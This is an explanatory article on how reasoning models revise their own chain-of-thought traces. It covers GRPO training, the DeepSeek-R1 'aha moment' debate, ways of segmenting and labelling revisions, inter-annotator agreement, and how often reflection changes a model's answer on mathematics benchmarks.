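# Self-revision in long chain-of-thought reasoning: telling progress from wandering

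## What a long reasoning trace is and what would count as progress

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. According to OpenAI, a trace takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Much of it resembles the scratch paper from a hard exam, with a line of algebra, a doubt about that line, a second attempt and a new idea. A revision is any part of the trace that goes back to an earlier step to check, correct, restate or replace it. Some revisions fix a solution that was going wrong, some repeat work that was already correct, and some introduce errors into correct work.

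Technically a trace is ordinary output. The programmer Armin Ronacher puts it bluntly: reasoning traces "really are just text", which the model writes into a scratchpad ahead of the final answer, with special markers so that software can separate the two. Because a language model produces each token from all the text before it, whatever goes into the trace becomes input for everything after it. That is how a revision can help at all, and also how it can do harm. (Whether the written steps match the computation inside the model is a separate question, and a hard one.)

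### How models come to write long traces

In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on complex problems when a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" made them write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Such a chain usually follows a single approach. If that approach fails, the model does not go back and explore another, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) observes. Two kinds of training teach reasoning models to go back and explore other approaches.

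Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce finished examples token by token. If the examples are full of second thoughts, the model learns to write them too. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. The model tries a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the program can compare the final answer with the known one.

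The Chinese company DeepSeek used an algorithm of this second kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for the model that started the argument about revision. It drew 16 attempts at each question, and attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, received the score

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. A pointless recheck in a correct solution is therefore encouraged as much as the step that solved the problem, while a sensible correction in a solution that later failed is discouraged. Over many questions, useful habits should be reinforced more than useless ones, but this is an imprecise way to teach a model when to revise.

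Distillation transfers the result to a small model with little compute. A developer collects traces from a large reasoning model and fine-tunes the small one on them. DeepSeek released several such small models, and researchers studying revision have used them heavily since.

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next token. At 1, it samples from its probabilities unchanged, and values in between favour the likelier tokens more strongly. Any temperature above 0 can give different traces for the same question, so researchers can compare a trace that contains a revision with one that doesn't.

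Two tests recur throughout the research, MATH-500 and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and it leaves little room for improvement. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B, a moderately sized model that anyone can download, scored 96.4% on it. AIME is harder and much smaller. Each year's two exams contain thirty problems in total, so a single problem changes a score by 3.3 percentage points.

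### The "aha moment" and the doubts about it

OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how much long traces could do, but OpenAI published neither the traces nor the training recipe. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a rival with visible traces, DeepSeek-R1, along with a more experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one trained only on general text). The reward covered the correctness of the final answer and the format of the output, but not the reasoning in between. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote over several attempts. Some sources, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9%, which is the figure from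 the paper's first version.

The traces grew longer during training, and DeepSeek singled out one from an intermediate version of the model. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returned to the original equation and started again. DeepSeek also reported a sudden rise in the word "wait" and read it as a sign that the model had learned to rethink without being taught. The excerpt in the paper ends just as the model is about to square both sides for the second time, as it had done before the "aha", so it doesn't show whether this revision, the most famous in the field, was useful.

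Within weeks, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They put 500 questions to a range of base models that had gone through no reinforcement learning, and most of them produced phrases like "recheck" and "let's try again". In the responses of one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, some revisions confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong thought. Others introduced an error into a right answer, or repeated without reaching a valid answer. The group coined the term "superficial self-reflection" for these last two patterns.

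None of those models was DeepSeek-V3-Base, the one DeepSeek had started from. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, March 2025) tested that model and found that it too wrote such passages before any reinforcement learning, including "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero wrote them more often, but on nearly half of the questions examined, its responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. The usual form of GRPO may also have contributed to the growth in length. It divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a longer wrong answer is penalized less per token, and training drifts towards long wrong answers.

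By October 2026 it was fairly clear where in training open models pick up the word "wait". Kou and colleagues traced it through the models' training records. In 18 runs of reinforcement learning on base models that did not use the word, MATH-500 accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 the word remained almost absent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens, although the prompt format had lowered its starting score. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of training, "wait" became common only after a middle stage that added reasoning traces to the data. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to about 13 occurrences per thousand tokens.

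That fits R1-Zero well enough, since the base model had the habit and training amplified it. It also means accuracy can improve a lot without the word "wait". But a model can go back over a step without marking it, so the absence of "wait" is weak evidence that the model didn't revise.

### Four kinds of revision

It helps to sort revisions by what they do to the earlier step before judging whether they help. The invented trace below is for the first problem of AIME 2025, which Google's *Gemini thinking* documentation gives as an example of a hard task: find the sum of all integer bases *b* > 9 for which 17 in base *b* divides 97 in base *b*.

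> In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Try b = 10: 97/17 isn't whole. Try b = 11: 106/18 isn't whole.
>
> I could keep trying bases forever, so let me divide algebraically instead. 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 54.
>
> Wait, 9 × 7 is 63, and 63 − 7 is 56. So 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56.
>
> Then b + 7 must divide 56. The only divisors of 56 larger than 16 are 28 and 56. So b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.
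>
> Let me check b = 21: 9 × 21 + 7 = 196, and 196/28 = 7. Good.
>
> Let me check b = 21 again: 9 × 21 + 7 = 196, and 196/28 = 7. Yes. The answer is 70.

The move from trying bases to doing algebra is a switch of approach. The abandoned work was correct but wasn't leading to a solution. Replacing 54 with 56 is a correction, which fixes a step and keeps the approach. The sentence about divisors of 56 is a reformulation because it states the sub-problem in new terms. Substituting *b* = 21 is a check.

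These categories overlap. A check that finds a mistake becomes a correction within a sentence or two, and a reformulation often introduces a new approach. Published schemes also draw the categories differently. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), for instance, distinguishes verification, where the model checks intermediate results, from backtracking, where it identifies an error and revises its earlier method. The switch to algebra in the invented trace does not clearly fit this scheme, because no error came before it. Liu and colleagues sort their patterns by outcome, so the same act of checking can fall under different patterns depending on whether it confirms an answer or ruins it.

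Many authors use "reflection" for all of this. It is more useful to limit the word to revision that comes after the trace has produced a candidate answer to the whole question. In the example, both checks of *b* = 21 are reflection, but the correction from 54 to 56 isn't.

### Three tests of progress

The simplest test of a revision is whether it adds something new that later steps use. The correction to 56 passes because the divisors follow directly from it. The first check of *b* = 21 fails because no later step depends on the calculation it adds. A careful reader can apply this test using the text alone, but for that reason it doesn't show whether the new material is any good.

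Another test is whether the revision raises the chance of a correct final answer. Let *x* be the trace up to some point, and let V(*x*) be the share of correct answers when the model continues from *x* many times. A revision passes if continuations from *x* that include it reach the correct answer more often than continuations from *x* that don't revise. Comparing V before and after the revision is misleading because V(*x*) already averages over everything the model might write next, including revisions. The average change in V across all possible next passages is therefore zero.

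d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, build a test of this family into their definition of an "aha moment". The model must have failed a problem at every earlier checkpoint in training and must seldom have changed strategy on it. At the current checkpoint, traces with a change of strategy must succeed more often than its traces on that problem overall, by some set margin. Moments that meet the definition turn out to be vanishingly rare.

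Then there is cost. Let Δp be the gain in the chance of a right answer, *v* the value of a right answer, *c* the price of a token, and *n* the net number of tokens the revision adds to the trace. The revision is worth its tokens if

*v* · Δp > *c* · *n*.

Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. A 500-token recheck therefore costs two cents. If it raises the chance of a right answer by one percentage point, it pays for itself whenever a right answer is worth more than $2. The net count *n* can be negative, since a good reformulation may save more tokens than it uses. A stricter accounting would also compare the gain with what the same tokens could have achieved elsewhere, for example in a fresh attempt at the question.

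A revision can pass one of these tests and fail another. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes what it calls an "Oops Moment", in which a model reaches the right result, rechecks it, and abandons it. In one case the recheck introduced a requirement about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs" that led to the wrong answer, 15. That revision passes the first test, because the requirement was new and later steps used it, but it fails the second. A reformulation that shortens the algebra on a problem the model would have solved anyway doesn't change accuracy, but it is still worth the tokens. A 5,000-token recheck that raises accuracy very slightly uses more tokens than most users would accept for that gain.

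Revision that fails all three tests is wandering. The second check of *b* = 21 is a clear example because it repeats the same numbers in the same order and could not realistically produce a different result. It closely resembles what Marjanović and colleagues call rumination, the repeated return to formulations already examined.

The first check is harder to judge. It changed nothing, but the model had no answer key, and a habit of checking once could be worthwhile over a thousand problems even if nearly every check finds no error. For checks, at least, it makes more sense to evaluate the habit over many traces than to judge a single instance.

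### Which traces can be studied

Only the first test can be done just by reading a trace. The others require generating many continuations from a chosen point in the trace, and comparing the trace with what happens inside the model requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Outsiders have very little of this access to the leading closed models of late 2026.

Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation states that Claude Fable 5.2 returns empty reasoning blocks by default. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and requests that try to elicit the reasoning in the answer may be refused. Users also cannot turn thinking off or supply the start of the reply, and Anthropic tells them to leave the temperature setting out. These restrictions rule out most of the standard experiments.

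OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens but doesn't show them through its API. Summaries are available for at least some of its models, including GPT-6 Astra, for which the hosting company Vercel documents how to request them. Google also charges for the full reasoning of its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models but outputs only summaries. Gemini 2.5 showed its reasoning at first. When users protested the change in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Massive Regression*, the company replied that the summary is "purely cosmetic" and that the model still reasons in full.

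A summary of a reasoning trace is nearly useless for studying revision, because it keeps the key ideas and tends to drop the repeated checks that a researcher wants to count, such as the fourth recheck of the same line.

So researchers use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can cut a trace in the middle, edit it, continue it a hundred times, read the model's internal activations or retrain the whole model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, but most studies use far smaller models because the number of experiments grows quickly. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro collected more than a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and still had to halve the training of the larger ones because they lacked computing power. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) uses distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

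The evidence is therefore strongest for small and mid-sized open models, many of them trained on R1's traces or similar ones, solving mathematics problems with checkable answers. We can only guess how far it applies to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Reasoning patterns differ even among open models. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, follows a very different pattern.

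## Finding and labelling the revisions in a trace

Anyone who wants to study revision must first decide where one unit of the trace ends and the next begins, and what to call each unit. These decisions can greatly affect how much revision a study finds. Two research groups both used GPT-4o as an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's text) on traces from the MATH-500 test. One group found revision in about one trace in 200, while the other found it in more than half.

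### Cutting the trace into units

The simplest way to segment a trace is to split it at line breaks, which gives the same result every time and doesn't change the text. DeepSeek-R1 puts line breaks between steps, but Marjanović and colleagues found that these breaks don't consistently match units of thought. A paragraph can begin with a calculation and end with a doubt about it, and a displayed equation can break one step into three. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a method in which several models look for defects in a trace, therefore splits only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of code generation and bug fixing, also splits at blank lines first, then splits any segment longer than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then".

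Others rely on marker words from the start. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) cuts at "Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", and at paragraph breaks where the reasoning changes. This suits R1-style models, which often open a revision with one of these words, but it finds only explicitly marked revisions. In the invented trace about number bases, only one of the five revisions, the correction to 56, starts with a word on the list. The method also produces false alarms, since "but" opens many sentences that revise nothing.

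A language model could instead cut the trace by meaning. *Reasoning Jury* decided against this because the cuts change from one run to the next and the model may alter the text while copying it. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the trace character for character. A program can check this instantly, which deals with the copying problem, but the cuts can still vary between runs.

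Labelling a trace also requires choosing a unit size. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) cuts traces into sentences and clauses with a median length of 16 tokens and a maximum of 125. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) argues for this kind of detail because a reasoning behaviour can take up less than a sentence. But a short segment means little by itself. "That gives 28 again" could be a first check or a fifth one, so the judge in *Routes of Reasoning* receives the full trace along with each segment. Unit size also changes the count, since one return to an old idea may be a single paragraph or ten clauses. Small units seem safer, because clauses are easy to join into longer episodes later, while splitting a labelled paragraph means labelling it again.

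### Who applies the labels

A keyword list is fast, transparent and reproducible. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared one with LLM judges at sorting steps into those that check earlier reasoning, those that retract it or turn to an alternative, and everything else. The keyword list and the judges gave the same label to more than 85% of steps, while two of the judges, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, agreed with each other on about 94%.

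This is weaker support than it sounds. The judge's prompt contained a single step and no surrounding trace, so the judge had little to go on except the wording, which is also all that a keyword list has. And raw agreement is easy to achieve when most items belong to one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of the two labellers uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

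d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro supply a good example of the difference. They worded their judge's instructions in five ways and compared the resulting labels on traces from a small Qwen model. On the traces from before training, the versions agreed 98.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.66. Working backwards, chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement, which is what happens when two judges each say "yes" at random to one trace in forty.

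People don't agree with one another very well either. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators labelled 34 logical reasoning traces from the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 34 from the ordinary version, with a kappa of 0.29 for the thinking version and 0.15 for the ordinary one. Relabelling under a revised scheme raised these to 0.48 and 0.19. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's test, volunteers judged, yes or no, whether a trace changes its approach, and kappa between pairs of volunteers averaged 0.42. On this evidence, I would not treat any one person's labels as the truth.

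Human labelling is still worth the trouble, because it forces people to write down what they mean. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* developed its categories on 48 traces, tested agreement on 8 more, and then labelled 104 traces containing 3,943 segments. The agreement test covered only 92 segments, which is a small sample. *Routes of Reasoning* fixed its definitions after a pilot of 20 traces, before training any classifier on the labels, so the definitions could not drift towards the result the researchers hoped for.

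Label counts can mislead unless the reader checks how each paper defines its labels. In *Routes of Reasoning*, "reflection" covers doubting, checking and correcting alike, so its frequency can't show how often a model fixes anything. *Reasoning Denoiser* reports that 48.8% of the steps Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME 2024 were repetitive, 24.1% irrelevant and 27.1% informative. But it counts a step as repetitive if a *later* step covers the same content more completely or decisively. A rough first attempt that the model later builds on can therefore count as noise, so the 48.8% figure doesn't mean that half the trace was pointless rechecking.

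### The Thoughtology taxonomy

The best-known scheme for labelling whole traces comes from Marjanović and colleagues, who read R1's traces by hand and repeatedly found the same four stages. The stages appear in order when the model works out how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total, given that it takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber.

1. Problem definition. The model restates the task and says what it has to find, here the total number of bolts.
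2. Bloom cycle. It breaks the problem into parts and works through them to a first answer: 2 blue bolts, 1 white bolt, 3 in total.
3. Reconstruction cycles. It reconsiders something from the bloom cycle, often after "Wait" or "Alternatively", and may reach an answer again. There can be none of these cycles or dozens. In the robe trace, the model asks three times what "half that much" refers to, and each time returns to 3.
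4. Final decision. It expresses confidence and gives the answer.

Reconstruction cycles come in three kinds. In a re-bloom, the model breaks the problem down in a new way and usually follows that approach to an answer. In rumination, it goes back over a formulation it has already examined. In abandonment, it starts on something new and drops it before reaching a result. Re-blooms tend to be long and the other two short.

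The bloom cycle has to end in an answer to the whole question, so everything in a reconstruction cycle comes after a candidate answer and counts as reflection. A correction inside the bloom cycle, like the change from 54 to 56 in the number-base example, gets no label of its own. The taxonomy therefore describes well what a model does once it has an answer, but captures almost nothing about how it reached that answer.

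To apply the scheme at scale, the group gave GPT-4o the rules and three hand-labelled examples for each question, then checked its labels. GPT-4o labelled 400 traces, 100 from each of four tasks: mathematics, questions with supplied context that may be wrong or irrelevant, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. The problem definition was about the same length in every task, and most of the difference in trace length came from reconstruction.

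The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to get shorter. In mathematics, a longer one appeared roughly every fifth cycle, though this varied a lot between questions. Questions with supplied context did not follow this pattern. When that context was distracting or irrelevant, the model gave a quick first answer and then reasoned at length about what the user wanted.

The exact boundaries may be unreliable, because, as *ReasoningFlow* points out, this taxonomy, like other early ones, came without any measure of agreement between annotators. The broad pattern is more believable, because it is large and shows up in another model. The group later ran two newer models on MATH-500. One of them, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, wrote longer traces than R1 and spent a larger share of them in the bloom cycle, but most of its tokens still went to reconstruction, and its cycles also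 shrank, with occasional spikes.

The other model, gpt-oss-120b, didn't fit the four stages. Its traces were much shorter and had neither the loops of rechecking nor the alternative attempts. The group calls this comparison preliminary, but it is enough to show that the stages describe R1 and models like it, and that a labeller who looks for reconstruction cycles in gpt-oss may find almost none.

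### A worked example: the round table

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many ways 8 people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. Two seatings count as the same if one is a rotation of the other.

R1's bloom cycle solves the problem by treating the three friends as one block. That leaves 6 units, which have 5! = 120 possible orders around the table, and the friends have 3! = 6 possible orders within the block. The answer is therefore 120 × 6 = 720, which is correct.

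The model then keeps going for at least twenty cycles. In cycle 2, a re-bloom, it fixes Pierre's seat to deal with rotations and gets 2 × 5! = 240. This conflicts with 720, and the model writes out the question of which is right. In cycle 13, which Marjanović and colleagues label as rumination, it considers fixing other people's seats, gets 240 again and repeats the question. In cycle 18 it starts on a formula and drops it within a sentence. In cycle 20, another re-bloom, it gets 480.

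Fixing Pierre's seat is a perfectly good idea. The trouble is the factor of 2. It counts the ways to put Rosa and Thomas in the two seats next to Pierre, one on each side, and so silently assumes that Pierre sits in the middle of the three. Pierre could just as well sit at the left or right end of the group. That gives 3 positions for Pierre within the group, 2 orders for Rosa and Thomas in the remaining two places, and 5! orders for the other five people:

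3 × 2 × 5! = 720

The two methods agree once the hidden assumption is gone. (The 480 is a curious case. It equals the number of seatings with Pierre at one end, which is exactly what 240 leaves out. But the model was still placing Rosa and Thomas on either side of Pierre, so it seems to have counted the same seatings twice.)

The example is useful because the labels don't match the quality of the work. Cycle 2 is new and wrong. It still had some value, because when two methods give different answers, at least one contains a mistake, and a model that found the mistake would have had good reason to trust 720. Cycle 13 repeats the conflict without revisiting the assumption. I could argue for either label for cycle 20. It fixes Pierre's seat as cycle 2 did, which looks like rumination, but it counts differently and reaches a new number. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about it, and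 a kappa of 0.4 or 0.5 probably results from many cases like this one.

### Measuring rumination without a labeller

Marjanović and colleagues also measure rumination directly from the words. Their first measure is the 5-gram repetition rate. A 5-gram is any run of five consecutive words, and the rate is the proportion of them that are repeats. A simple way to calculate it is

*R* = 1 − (number of different 5-grams) / (number of all 5-grams).

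The second measure is the entropy of the vocabulary, normalised for length. If a text has *N* words, and the word *w* occurs *c*(*w*) times, then *p*(*w*) = *c*(*w*)/*N* and

*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log₂ *p*(*w*) / log₂ *N*,

where the sum runs over the different words. *H* is 1 if every word occurs once and falls towards 0 as a few words take over. Rumination should raise *R* and lower *H*.

The ten words "so the total is 720 so the total is 720" contain six 5-grams, and the last is the same as the first, so *R* = 1 − 5/6, or about 17%. The five different words each have *p* = 0.2, so *H* = log₂ 5 / log₂ 10 = 2.32/3.32, or about 0.70.

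The text "so the total is 720 that gives us 720 seatings" is also ten words long. No 5-gram repeats, so *R* = 0, and *H* is about 0.94 because only "720" occurs twice. The second half adds no more to the solution than it did in the previous example, but the text shows little or no repetition on either measure. A model can ruminate for pages without much effect on *R* if it paraphrases itself.

Wording can also repeat when the work is new. If a model tests the number bases from 10 to 48 and writes "and check whether it divides" each time, the phrase repeats 38 times even though every division is new. Quoting the question also repeats wording, but this repetition sometimes does indicate rumination. In one R1 trace about a 200 GB download that has to start again after a forced reboot, the model repeatedly returns to the words "restart the download from the beginning" to check whether the download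 really restarts from the beginning, even though it had the right answer, 160 minutes, all along.

R1's repetition rate rose with the difficulty of mathematics problems, and its lexical diversity fell. One would expect this if the model returns to the same ideas when it is stuck, but length may explain some of the effect, because harder problems usually get longer traces. New words become scarce in a long text, so the numerator of *H* levels off while log₂ *N* keeps growing. *H* can therefore fall even if the model never returns to an old idea. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the rumination rate across the four tasks didn't simply follow the time spent on reconstruction. A cleaner test would compare stretches of equal length from easy and hard problems.

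### Why published frequencies differ a hundredfold

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found what they call a reasoning shift in 3 of 500 traces from DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, and in 2 of 500 at temperature 0.05. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found self-correction in 21 to 55% of responses from thinking models, depending on the benchmark. In a separate comparison of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the range on MATH-500 was 60 to 92%. The table sets the two methods side by side for that test.

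| | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Nyandwi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek-R1 | Four thinking models of 4 to 9 billion parameters |
| What counts | An explicit cue such as "wait", plus a material change to the earlier plan | Any explicit revision or correction of an earlier statement |
| Filter before the judge | List of cue words | None |
| What the judge receives | At most 4,096 characters of the trace | The full output and the correct answer |
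| Share of traces | 0.4–0.6% | 54.6% |

The models differ, but one of the four small ones is a distilled version of R1, so that can hardly account for a factor of a hundred. The definitions explain part of the gap. Replacing 54 with 56 is a self-correction for Nyandwi and colleagues. For d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro it is doubtful at best, and their instructions to human annotators exclude small arithmetic fixes outright. (The judge's instructions are looser than the human ones, since they also accept a repaired contradiction. The humans who validated the judge were answering a slightly different question.)

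The broad definition also has a gap. The judge should answer "true" if the trace revises or corrects an earlier statement, and "false" if it never revisits or corrects one. A trace that only rechecks a correct line fits neither description. The 54.6% probably includes some of these traces.

The filters matter as well. The long list of cue words seems unlikely to miss shifts in the small Qwen model that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro mainly studied. People who read 100 of its responses without any cue word found no shifts. I'm more worried about the cut at 4,096 characters, about a thousand tokens of English. Nyandwi and colleagues found that self-correction first appears about a third of the way into a trace, on average. In a trace of 5,000 tokens, that is well beyond the cut, if the cut keeps the beginning. The judge is also told to "Be conservative; these events are rare", and every uncertain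 verdict becomes a "no".

One of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results suggests that the detector misses many shifts. It found them in 2.2 to 3.0% of traces from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. If the detector were accurate, R1 would change course several times less often than GPT-4o. Nyandwi and colleagues found the opposite, far more plausible order on MATH-500, with rates of 54.6% for thinking models and 12.5% for the others. The GPT-4o detector's rate also varies between analyses of the same small Qwen model, on the same test and at the same temperature, from 2.2% in the main results to 0.3% in a comparison of detectors.

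The agreement scores don't settle the matter. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report a kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o and the majority of human annotators, but on only 20 traces, and the average kappa with individual annotators was 0.51. Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other judges on 600 responses and got kappas of 0.53 to 0.82 for self-correction. They also checked 120 traces by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of decisions, though that figure pools six behaviours. Their validation is much stronger, but agreement shows that labellers apply a definition in the same way, and the two groups could each apply their own definition perfectly and still get very different results.

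Longer traces are more likely to contain at least one revision, even if revisions are no more frequent per step. If each step has a 1% chance of being a correction, independently of the others, a 20-step trace has an 18% chance of containing at least one correction, and a 200-step trace has an 87% chance. Nyandwi and colleagues checked for this by comparing responses of similar length. Among text-only models, thinking models still corrected themselves more often in every length group except the shortest.

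The figure of 0.4 to 0.6% is best read as a lower bound on abrupt, announced changes of plan, mostly early in the trace. We can infer very little from it about how often R1 revises. The higher figures better indicate how many traces contain some correction, at least for small open models on benchmark questions, though they may be somewhat too high.

### A short labelling protocol

1. Cut the trace into sentences or clauses with a fixed program, and check that the pieces rejoin into the original text. Use marker words as a feature to study later, never as a condition for being a revision.
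2. Give each unit one label for the act (check, correction, reformulation, switch of approach, or none) and a separate one for whether it adds anything new. The second label is what separates a re-bloom from rumination.
3. Write the definitions on a pilot set, with examples of borderline cases such as cycle 20 above. Then freeze them and move to fresh traces.
4. Show the judge the whole trace. Hide the correct answer, or knowledge of it may leak into the labels and spoil any later comparison with accuracy. Don't tell the judge how common revisions are, and allow "unclear" as an answer.
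5. Have at least two people label a few hundred units independently, including plenty that the judge marked as revisions and plenty that it didn't. Report kappa for each label. With 20 items, a single disagreement moves raw agreement by five points.
6. Report revisions per thousand tokens as well as the share of traces that contain one, and give both figures under a narrow and a broad definition.

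## Checking whether revisions change the answer

Labels describe what a revision does to the text around it. For reflection, the revision that comes after a candidate answer, we can also use a simpler check and compare the answers before and after it. This requires only a way to find the answers in a trace and an answer key to grade them, so nobody has to decide whether a passage is rumination or a re-bloom.

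### Tracking candidate answers

In October 2025 a group of researchers ran this check on eight reasoning models. Their method has three steps.

1. A language model reads the problem and the numbered lines of the trace, and lists every line that gives an answer to the whole question. It doesn't solve the problem or judge the answers. It may do a trivial last step, so if the problem asks for the last three digits of a number and the trace arrives at 7,000,456, it records 456.
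2. A program compares each candidate with the known answer and marks it right or wrong.
3. Each candidate after the first counts as the result of one reflection, which the researchers classify by comparing it with the candidate before.

A reflection can leave the answer unchanged, whether it is right or wrong, turn a right answer into a wrong one, replace a wrong answer with a different wrong one, or correct a wrong answer. Reflections that leave the answer unchanged are called confirmatory, and those that correct a wrong answer are called corrective.

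In R1's trace on the round-table problem, for example, the cycles described above gave 720, 240, 240 and 480, and the correct answer is 720. Considering only those four cycles, the first revision changes a right answer to a wrong one, the second is confirmatory because it keeps 240, and the third replaces one wrong answer with another. Confirmatory revisions therefore include those that keep a wrong answer.

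The method records an answer whenever the trace states one, even as a question ("So the answer is 5?" counts). In the example, it recorded 240 even though R1 never settled on that answer. Some of the changes it finds are therefore comparisons between two results rather than revisions.

The group used five mathematics benchmarks, for a total of 3,427 traces per model: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 with 32 traces per problem, the AMC (an easier contest that leads to the AIME) with four, and OlympiadBench and MATH-500 with one. Four people checked 426 extracted candidates from 100 traces. They agreed that the line contained a candidate answer in 94.1% of cases, and that the extracted answer had the right form in 94.0%.

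### What eight models did after their first answer

Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The table gives each model's averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 5,061 | 894 |
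| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 7,900 | 2,633 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Reflection added between about 1.5 and 3.5 points of accuracy. The researchers put its share of the tokens at 16.8 to 47.8%, depending on the model. (Dividing the averages in the table gives 15 to 41%, probably because long traces weigh more in those averages and spend proportionally less on reflection.)

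The models also reflected more on easier problems. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, generated about 49% of its tokens after its first answer on MATH-500 but only 23% on AIME 2025. Magistral stated an answer about nine times per trace on MATH-500 and about four times on AIME. A hard problem can still get more reflection in total, since its trace is much longer.

Continuing past the first answer helped Qwen3-8B much more on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024, so this effort may be less misplaced than it looks. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, which means at least two thirds of the wrong first answers ended up right. On AIME 2024 it rose only from 81.7% to 82.1%, a net gain equal to about 2% of the wrong first answers.

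Models may be able to repair slips on easy problems but not real misunderstandings on hard ones. Some of the apparent repairs may also be errors in extracting the answers. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong on only 39 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, and about 6% of extracted candidates had the wrong form. If the first candidate is extracted incorrectly and a later one correctly, the trace appears to contain a repair. This is more likely on MATH-500, where answers can be fractions, intervals or expressions, than on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The published averages don't show how much of the gain this explains, so finding out would require reading the 39 traces.

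### Rare corrections can repair many errors

A figure such as "under 2% of reflections are corrective" depends on how often the model repeats itself, so it doesn't show on its own whether reflection helps. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, and 700 first answers are right. Revision repairs 45 of the 300 wrong answers and spoils 15 of the right ones, so 730 final answers are right and accuracy rises from 70% to 73%. Suppose also that each trace contains four reflections, and each repair takes one of them. The 45 repairs are then about 1.1% of the 4,000 reflections, but they fix 15% of the wrong first answers.

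| 45 repairs as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| all 4,000 reflections | 1.1% |
| all 1,000 traces | 4.5% |
| the 300 traces with a wrong first answer | 15% |
| the 60 traces that ended with a different mark | 75% |

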